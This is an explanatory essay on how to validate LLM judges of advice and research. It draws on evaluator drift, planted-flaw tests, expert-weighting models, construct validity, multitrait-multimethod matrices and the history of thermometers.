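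Sometimes an evaluator changes without its users knowing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator. In May 2026, the experiment's main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and model name, it was zero in all eight runs. The researchers concluded that an unannounced update to the model was the only plausible explanation. An update is the most likely explanation, but a fault elsewhere in the system could also produce exactly zero in every run.

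LLM judges can also drift gradually. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which collected judgments from several chatbots twice a day, suggests that slow drift may reflect changes in public knowledge and sentiment. Drift of this kind resembles a counsellor changing their mind, so a researcher may not want to treat it as an error.

Human standards drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of unchanged AI models. For 17 of 18 models, people became significantly more likely over time to vote that both replies were bad. The average increase was 1.40 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking those votes for a single model would have thought it was getting worse. When the researchers subtracted the trend in pairs that did not include each model, the average increase fell to 0.19 points.

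Researchers can check LLM judges the same way, by having them rescore a fixed set of items at regular intervals. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study with a probability of at least 86%, while detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would take about 100. These checks can show that scores have changed, but not which version of the judge was better.

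### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The new version of Mistral Small would probably look stable on a retest, because a judge that gives almost everything the same score has little room to change. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index in 2003 that avoids rewarding this. They wanted to measure expertise in fields without a gold standard, and argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides one by the other:

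CWS = variance between items / variance within repeated ratings of the same item

Suppose a judge rates each of three replies about the job twice, giving (8, 8), (5, 6) and (2, 3). The averages are 8, 5.5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 5.33.

1. The variance between replies is 2 × (2.67² + 0.17² + 2.83²) / 2 ≈ 15.17. The first 2 is the number of ratings per reply, and the last is the number of replies minus one.
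2. The squared distances of the ratings from their own reply's average add up to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing the total by three, one for each repeated pair, gives a variance within replies of 0.33.
3. The index is 15.17 / 0.33, or about 45.

A second judge who gives (6, 6), (5, 6) and (5, 5) changes only one rating and is therefore more consistent than the first, but barely distinguishes between the replies and gets an index of only 3.

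A third judge might ignore the advice and give one point for every 50 words, estimating the length by eye. If the replies are about 400, 275 and 125 words long, this judge could easily also give (8, 8), (5, 6) and (2, 3), and would get the same index of 45. If the judge counted the words exactly, the repeated ratings would be identical and the index would be infinite.

The index has nevertheless done fairly well where researchers could check it. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, asked 20 students to add and multiply numbers in their heads under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers to putt towards a target from nine places. They ranked the participants by the index, which ignores the correct answers, and by accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is impressive because the index used only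 how far the ball travelled, not the target's position. However, ranking people by how close they came to the group's average response worked better, with a correlation of 0.89 for golf.

Weiss and colleagues also describe earlier successes in fields such as medicine and auditing, where experts scored higher than novices. In simulated air traffic control, scores fell when there were more planes to manage and rose with training, even after the number of errors had stopped falling.

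Results were less encouraging in aviation. In *Measuring expertise in weather related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. Scores on the index did not differ significantly between the groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The pilots distinguished most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. Memory may have made the ratings more consistent, and for a second study Pauley and colleagues added a task designed to make participants rely on it less.

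Critics object that the index doesn't show whether a judge is responding to the right thing, as with the judge of length. Weiss and colleagues accept this, but reply that a high score is necessary for expertise though not sufficient, and that researchers need knowledge of the field to choose a response that is central to the task. This justifies rejecting a judge for a low score, at least when the items really differ in quality. It gives less reason to trust a judge with a high score. The students and golfers were trying to be accurate and had no tempting substitute for the right answer. A judge of advice could rely on many substitutes, including length, warmth and confidence, and using any of them consistently would raise the judge's score.

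### Comparing a reply with its copy

Researchers can catch some of these errors by giving a judge two replies constructed to be equally good. If the replies are identical, the judge should declare a tie. If it has to choose, it should pick each position about half the time, and any systematic preference is an error.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between identical replies "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in total darkness. Two LLM judges were given 102 pairs of identical replies under a neutral prompt and a stricter one, and neither ever preferred one copy to the other. Another judge did so twice. The choice of test items affects the result. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical texts a tie but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank replies. Combining these results would give an error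 rate of 67%, although the judge made no errors on the pairs that contained text.

Identical copies are easy to spot, so a harder test uses replies that differ only in wording. Usami and colleagues made 60 pairs of such replies, with both replies in a pair meeting the same checklist, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B always picked a winner, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it picked the same position both times. Qwen2.5-14B also picked a winner almost every time, but in 27 pairs it chose the same reply in both orders, so it was responding to something in the text.

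That response is an error only if the replies were equally good. Usami and colleagues had no independent check of this and left such pairs out of their main study. The problem is worse for advice, where wording can be part of the quality. "Ask your partner how long you could both stand living apart" and "Determine the maximum acceptable duration of separation" recommend the same thing, but a judge could reasonably prefer the first. It is safer to change details that should not matter, such as the name of the person asking.

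A judge can also pass every test of this kind by calling every pair a tie. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, its rate of false preferences between replies that met the same checklist fell from 26% to zero. But when one reply met one more requirement than the other, it picked the better reply 50% of the time, down from 94%.

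## Tests with planted flaws and known answers

A researcher can test a judge by copying a reply and deliberately making the copy clearly worse. The copy then deserves a lower score than the original, even if nobody can say what score the original deserves, as with the reply that advises delaying. A judge that calls every pair a tie will fail this test.

Suppose the researcher adds the sentence "Your partner can work from anywhere, so this should be easy to arrange" to one copy of the advice. The person asking never said that, so the advice now relies on an invented fact. In another copy, the researcher deletes a warning not to resign before the new contract arrives. A good judge should mark down both copies. If the researcher changes only the tone or length, the judge's verdict should stay the same.

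1. The researcher collects replies that are good enough for the planned damage to make them worse.
2. For each reply, the researcher makes damaged copies with one flaw each, and harmless copies that differ only on the surface.
3. People who don't know which copy is which confirm that the damaged copies are worse and the harmless ones are not.
4. The judge scores every version, and the researcher counts the errors.

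Testing a judge on both damaged copies and harmless edits yields two error rates. The miss rate is the share of damaged copies that the judge fails to mark down, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless edits that change its verdict. Both are needed because it is easy to bring either one to zero if the other is ignored. A judge that gives every reply a 7 raises no false alarms but misses every flaw, and one that marks down every edited copy catches every flaw but also penalizes every harmless edit.

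Changing a judge's instructions can reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares LLM judges' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

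Planted flaws can also expose a judge that scores warmth instead of quality, which measuring agreement could not do. If the planted flaw is a deleted warning about resigning, the reply is about as warm as before, so that judge will miss the flaw.

### How LLM judges did

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports a test of whether seven LLM judges could tell, across four domains, when a claim went further than its evidence. One LLM edited the claims, and an LLM from a different family checked the edits. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited claims without knowing which was which. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

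| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Should change the verdict** | |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, as from "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which the effect appeared | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a standing property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
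| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **Should not change the verdict** | |
| Reordering clauses | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the planted overstatements. All seven were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain. A judge of advice with this weakness might not react when "living apart for a year may work" becomes "living apart for a year will work".

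The miss rate may understate how often the judges noticed a flaw. They gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts with a cut-off, so a flaw that lowered a score without moving it across the cut-off counted as a miss. Even a small drop would be enough for a judge to tell the original from its damaged copy.

Harmless edits turned out to be hard to make. When the LLM lengthened sentences, it used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67.4% of the 46 padded sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed. Filtering out such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether an added explanation changes what a sentence claims. The researchers excluded both kinds of edit that added length, so their false alarm rate doesn't cover length, which is one of the things a judge is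 most likely to mistake for quality. Tone is a further difficulty in advice, because making a reply colder is harmless if the judge is supposed to score accuracy but a flaw if it is supposed to score empathy.

Delcourt and colleagues borrowed their method from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small defects in a program to see whether its tests catch them. They defined 11 ways to damage a diagram. A simple program made some of the changes, such as deleting a concept or reversing a relationship, and an LLM added elements that looked plausible but did not belong. Three LLMs, each tested with two prompts, acted as judges and listed the problems they found. Another program counted a flaw as caught if a listed problem was close enough in meaning to a description of the damage.

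A judge that lists enough complaints will catch many planted flaws by accident, so Delcourt and colleagues also had people check the 428 complaints that the six judges made about ten diagrams without planted flaws. The annotators upheld 63.7% of the complaints from GPT-5.3-Codex, 35.5% from GPT-5 mini and 31.6% from a small Gemma 4 model. The planted-flaw test and the manual check ranked the judges in largely the same order. This is encouraging because planting flaws takes much less work, but the comparison covered only six judges and the manual check was not very reliable. The annotators initially gave the same label to only 65% of the complaints, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, and an additional annotator settled the rest.

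### Two judges who pass and disagree

A planted-flaw test compares each reply only with damaged copies of itself, so it can't show which of two sound replies is better. For example, one judge might always favour taking the job and another might always favour staying with the partner. If both mark down invented facts and missing warnings, and neither reacts to formatting, both would pass the test without an error but choose opposite replies to the person with the job offer.

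A test with planted flaws covers only the flaws that somebody thought of planting. A judge might catch every invented fact but fail to notice that a reply answers the question about the job while ignoring the person's evident fear of losing their partner. Such flaws are harder to plant because they involve the whole reply rather than one sentence. The original reply also has to be sound in the respect that the planted flaw is meant to damage. If the person has already signed the new contract, deleting a warning against resigning before signing improves the reply, and a judge that rewards the deletion is right.

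### Seed questions for expert panels

Researchers can also give a judge some questions with known answers and use the results to decide how far to trust the judge on the others. Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a widely used version of this method for panels of experts. Organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency have commissioned studies that use the model to estimate quantities for which there is not enough data.

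The experts answer the questions of interest and some seed questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the researcher does or soon will. A panel of counsellors might estimate how many of 200 couples in an unpublished study were still together after living apart for a year. For each question, experts typically give a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a high figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

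If an expert judges these chances well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures how far the expert departs from this pattern. With N seed questions, the researcher calculates

2N × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four bands

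where s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the expected share. The score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would get a total at least this large by luck, using a standard approximation (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four bands, so the total is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. The second expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, and the counts in the four bands are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The total is then 21.1 and the score is about 0.0001.

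An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score rewards ranges that are narrow compared with a background range set by the researcher. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If one of two experts scores 0.83 for calibration and 1 for information, and the other scores 0.10 and 2, their products are 0.83 and 0.20, so they get 81% and 19% of the weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more between experts. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the highest calibration score was typically 890,000 times the lowest.

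### Evidence for and against weighting experts

The 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In 32 studies, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted panel on the seed questions, but this test favors the weighted panel because the weights came from the same questions. Researchers can rarely test the weights on the questions of interest, whose answers usually remain unknown. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over all the ways to make that split. The weighted panel did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if weighting made no difference.

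That result depends on how one measures success, because Colson and Cooke again multiplied calibration by information. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted panels gave narrower ranges, with about twice the information of the equal-weight panels but only about 75% of their calibration. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid overconfidence might therefore prefer equal weights. The evidence for weighting is clearer for middle estimates. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier analysis of older studies in which the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

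Critics found weaker effects by leaving out one seed question at a time. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in nine of 14 older studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against weighting, because it raises the weight of experts who answered that question badly, just when the panel has to answer it. They also point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from published ones. The bias is real, though Cooke was defending his own method. On balance, the evidence suggests that weighting helps somewhat with questions like the seed questions.

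### The assumption that skill transfers

All these tests use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. The classical model also requires that performance on seed questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. This is plausible when both kinds of question concern similar quantities and differ only in whether anyone has measured those quantities yet. It is less plausible for personal advice, because a counsellor could forecast breakups very well and still give careers far more weight than the client would on reflection.

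The same problem arises when someone trusts an LLM judge with advice because it does well on questions with an answer key. Norman and colleagues found that judges can change rank sharply between benchmarks. Research is useful for examining this because some research decisions produce measurable results and others depend on opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on tasks with measurable results, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human expert baseline.

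Models have done much worse at predicting experts' opinions of research ideas. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had eleven leading models sort pitches for management research into four tiers of quality. The models were right 31% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Models that the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did better, so the leading models did poorly at least partly because they lacked relevant examples. But the trained models may have learned what editors accept, which is not always the best research.

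*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares the ranks of 11 models on a coding benchmark and on a test of choosing between two ways to continue a long task. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on coding and second on the choice test, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on coding and tenth on the choice test. The two sets of ranks were positively correlated, but the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.89, so the relationship could be very weak or very strong.

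### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Like personal advice, such proposals have no answer key, and the consequences of choosing badly may take a long time to appear.

The labels came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues labeled two proposals at a time, using the scores of one researcher who reported strong confidence about both after the discussion and whose scores for them differed by at least two points. The proposal that researcher scored higher became the correct answer. This left 92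 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50 of the 135.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the label. These researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on pairs where one of them had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing.

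A score of 60% on 92 pairs is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best score among them would average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

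Each label rests on one researcher's opinion, which limits what any score on this test can mean. If the label and the check were equally noisy signs of an opinion that researchers share, each would match that opinion about 87% of the time, since the two would then agree with each other at a rate of 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. Even a model that always matched the shared opinion would then score only about 87%.

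The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in all. A reader commenting on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had been able to confer while the models had not. An author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

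How the comparisons were selected matters even more. Researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% only among the comparisons where a researcher still felt strongly confident, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The 77% therefore describes pairs that at least one researcher found easy. Like a planted-flaw test, *TASTE* provides little evidence about close choices, where someone would most want a judge's help.

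Recordings of the discussions suggest why the other pairs were difficult. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and an experiment might settle that. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. The labels record these researchers' preferences, and nobody compared them with the results of doing the research, so a model that disagreed with a label might have picked the more useful project.

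## Checking whether a judge measures what it claims to measure

No single outside measure fully captures the value of a research proposal, and psychologists have long had the same problem measuring qualities such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed that researchers state what the quality should and should not be related to, then test those predictions together.

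"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That is weak evidence, because ambitious students might sweat too. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking. They are almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which would be surprising if the test measured ambition. No single result is decisive, but anxiety explains all of them better than ambition does.

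A researcher could test an LLM judge of advice the same way. If its scores measure quality, they should fall when someone plants a flaw in a reply. Experienced counsellors' replies should score higher on average than first-year students' replies. Scores should vary little with length and not at all with the name of the person asking. Each result could have another explanation (experienced counsellors may write longer replies, for example), but few other explanations would account for all of them.

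If the experienced counsellors' replies score no higher, the judge may not be measuring quality, experienced counsellors may not give better advice, or the study may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory after such a failure, but only if they test the revised version on new data. The method works best when the predictions are hardly in doubt, and few predictions about advice are that secure. Even the value of experience is uncertain, given the mixed evidence on therapists' training.

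The people using the scores also need to agree on what the measured quality means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. People could disagree in the same way about whether a judge measures "good advice", which has at least as many meanings.

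Correlations can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects the intended quality. If quality is defined as unrelated to length, and the scores correlate with length at 0.40, then at least 0.40² = 16% of their consistent variation is irrelevant, so at most 84% is relevant. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant measure, such as a count of the person's circumstances that the reply takes into account, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%. More studies could narrow the range between 36% and 84%.

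Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists check whether their measures are valid, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The labels used to validate LLM judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested simple predictors that used only the surface form of two replies. These predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of length by making sure that preferred replies were not longer than rejected ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter reply was right on 59.7% of pairs.

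### Two judges, wisdom and warmth

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. A researcher measures at least two qualities, or traits, by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. For example, judges A and B might each score 200 replies for wisdom and warmth.

| | A's wisdom scores | A's warmth scores | B's wisdom scores |
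|---|---|---|---|
| A's warmth scores | 0.80 | | |
| B's wisdom scores | 0.28 | 0.35 | |
| B's warmth scores | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.28 between the two judges' wisdom scores gives no sign that they share any idea of wisdom beyond warmth. Each judge's wisdom scores correlate far more strongly with that judge's own warmth scores, at 0.80 and 0.70. A's wisdom scores even correlate more with B's warmth scores than with B's wisdom scores. If each judge's wisdom scores reflected only an impression of warmth, plus random error, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.28, exactly as in the table.

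Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits by different methods (here 0.40 and 0.35), and preferably more strongly than scores for different traits by the same method (0.80 and 0.70). The pattern of correlations between traits should also be similar whichever method is used.

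Unlike a measure of agreement, the matrix can reveal an error that both judges share. Suppose the judges' warmth scores correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.50. Their wisdom scores would then correlate at 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53, which looks like reasonable agreement about wisdom. But A's wisdom scores would correlate at 0.76 with B's warmth scores, more strongly than with B's wisdom scores, which would expose the problem. This works only for qualities the researcher thought to include. If both judges were scoring length instead of wisdom, and length had little to do with warmth, this matrix would not reveal the error. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that nobody can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait.

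When they applied their requirements to published data, most measures did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's low reliability, 0.28, explains part of the gap. The best results came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who had lived alongside their teammates for six days. Their ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with their teammates' ratings, higher than almost every correlation with a different trait. The correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings was only 0.14 for "unshakable poise".

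Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Two LLMs following the same instructions are fairly similar methods. An LLM's agreement with a counsellor's rating, or with a count of the facts in the person's message that the reply takes into account, would be stronger evidence of validity.

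Statisticians have since refined the procedure. Raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, so Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, measure each trait with several items, estimate what the correlations would be without the error, and test each requirement statistically. They also warn against assuming that differences between methods are just noise. If the two "methods" are a client and a counsellor, their scores may differ because they want different things from advice.

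### How thermometers improved

Physicists once had to do something similar to comparing judges only with each other, which may seem circular. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how they developed reliable thermometers without a true temperature to check them against. They could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on each instrument and divide the space between into 100 degrees, but different liquids expand differently. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, physicists needed to already know the temperature.

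Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem in the 18th century by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. The readings of mercury thermometers came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which others disputed.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer against a minimum requirement, that instruments of the same type agree with each other even when he changed something that should not matter. Mercury thermometers failed when he changed the glass. Where an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so he chose air. Granados Mateo stresses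 in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed air thermometers were more consistent but did not prove they were correct.

In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold before anyone would trust them, but later people trusted the thermometer even when it disagreed with their hands. Cronbach and Meehl compare thermometers with intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores tended to match teachers' judgments. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists considered the child's study skills or the teachers' bias before they blamed the test.

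Agreement between very different instruments also helped. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and all gave about −40°C. Critics of Josiah Wedgwood's clay thermometer for very high temperatures had a similar argument. NYU's notes quote Chang's view that none of the critics' standards was better established than Wedgwood's, but that they agreed with each other.

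Some of this carries over to judges of advice. Researchers can apply Regnault's test by rewording a judge's instructions, which is like changing the glass. The judge fails if its verdicts then change. Cases that nearly everyone agrees on can serve as a rough starting point, as the sense of touch did. For example, nearly everyone agrees that resigning this afternoon without a contract is a bad idea. Researchers could keep the judges that get such cases right and use them to examine harder ones.

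Regnault's test doesn't fully apply to judges, because it assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong, but two good counsellors can disagree about the job without either being wrong. The test also can't show which of two types of instrument is right when each is consistent but they disagree with each other. Regnault was lucky that air thermometers were much more consistent than mercury ones. With judges, one kind of model could easily favour accepting the job every time while another favours delaying.

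Temperature is also part of precise laws about gases and heat engines, so an error in measuring it would show up as a mismatch with those laws. No comparable law describes how much a wise reply should improve someone's life. Judges also have a problem that thermometers don't, because developers train models to score well with a judge, and this can make a judge that used to work unreliable.

### Borsboom, Messick and Kane

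In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected much of Cronbach and Meehl's approach. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations are at most evidence of this. Suppose the longer replies in some set always happened to be wiser. Word count would then rank the replies perfectly by wisdom without measuring it, because making a reply wiser without lengthening it would leave the count unchanged.

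This standard is demanding for advice, because replies may not have a single quality of goodness that could cause a judge's scores. A judge may instead combine accuracy, tact and practicality, using its own weights. "Good advice" would then be a summary, like a cost-of-living index, and it would make little sense to ask whether the judge detects it.

Samuel Messick, whose account Borsboom and colleagues were attacking, had made validity depend on how people interpret and use scores, including the consequences of that use. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Michael Kane turned this view into a working method, in which the researcher sets out the argument that leads from a score to a decision and then tests its weakest steps. Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to decide which of two replies to send. Its argument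 might be:

1. The judge applies its criteria correctly to the text.
2. It would reach the same verdict on another run, or with reworded instructions.
3. Replies that meet the criteria tend to serve people better.
4. Sending the reply that scores higher therefore does more good than harm, even if many people end up receiving similar advice.

Planted flaws provide evidence for the first step and retests for the second. Neither provides much evidence for the third step, where an argument about personal advice is most likely to fail.

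A company can use Kane's method without settling whether good advice is one thing or several. Borsboom's question still matters, though, because it affects how long the argument will hold. If a judge works only because wiser replies have so far been longer, it will stop working once a developer trains a model to pad its replies. But a judge could measure warmth perfectly by Borsboom's standard and still be a poor way to choose between the replies about the job. His standard is easiest to apply to narrow qualities that a researcher can add to a reply or remove from it.

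### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured narrow qualities of this kind in AI emotional support. They took 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna replied to each post three times, once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviours and rated the strength of each behaviour they found from 1 to 4. They were told to describe what a reply did, without considering whether it was the right thing to say.

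Chi and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measures whose scores rise and fall together, and found three groups. Soothing covers validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframing covers offering another interpretation, explaining relevant psychology and disagreeing with the person about who is to blame. Endorsing covers treating the person's unproven assumptions as fact, agreeing about who is to blame and intensifying emotions. Endorsing barely correlated with soothing (0.04) or reframing (−0.10), while soothing and reframing correlated with each other at 0.31. A reply could therefore be very comforting whether or not it accepted the person's version of events.

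This analysis averaged scores from two LLMs given the same instructions, so it does not meet Campbell and Fiske's standard of using different methods. Some of the grouping may reflect how LLMs interpret the rubric. However, if the judges had simply given the replies they preferred higher scores on everything, the soothing and endorsing scores would have been correlated, and they were not.

Some of the rubric's scoring rules are odd. A reply that doesn't mention feelings scores 0 for emotional validation, but "You're probably overreacting a bit" scores 1, although it is arguably worse. Telling someone who blames themselves that they did nothing wrong counts as disagreeing about blame. That probably explains why disagreeing about blame was related to soothing (0.35) as well as to reframing (0.49).

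Chi and colleagues then compared the LLM judges with two groups of people. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 replies, and 94 US adults without clinical training each read one post and its three replies.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with friend persona, in standard deviations | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Change with therapist persona, in standard deviations | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
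| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of each LLM judge with the experts' average (kappa) | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.63 and 0.65 |
| Reliability of one lay rater (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviours both experts found that lay raters also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours both experts called absent that lay raters also called absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

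The persona results show the kind of group difference that Cronbach and Meehl recommended looking for. One would expect a friend to take the person's side more than a therapist does, and the scores match that expectation. The difference in endorsing grew from about 0.3 to 0.43 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for length, so longer replies do not explain it. After the same adjustment, the difference in soothing was no longer reliable.

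On endorsing, the LLM judges agreed with the experts' average more than the experts agreed with each other, which is possible because an average is less noisy than a single expert's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.57 for the average of two experts who agree at a kappa of 0.40. The two LLM judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75 on endorsing. If we treat these kappas as reliabilities, the highest agreement we could expect between a judge and the experts' average is √(0.75 × 0.57) ≈ 0.65, which is about what Chi and colleagues found.

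The judges may therefore have captured nearly everything the experts had in common. But this is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also deliberately included many replies with very high or very low endorsing scores, which tends to raise agreement.

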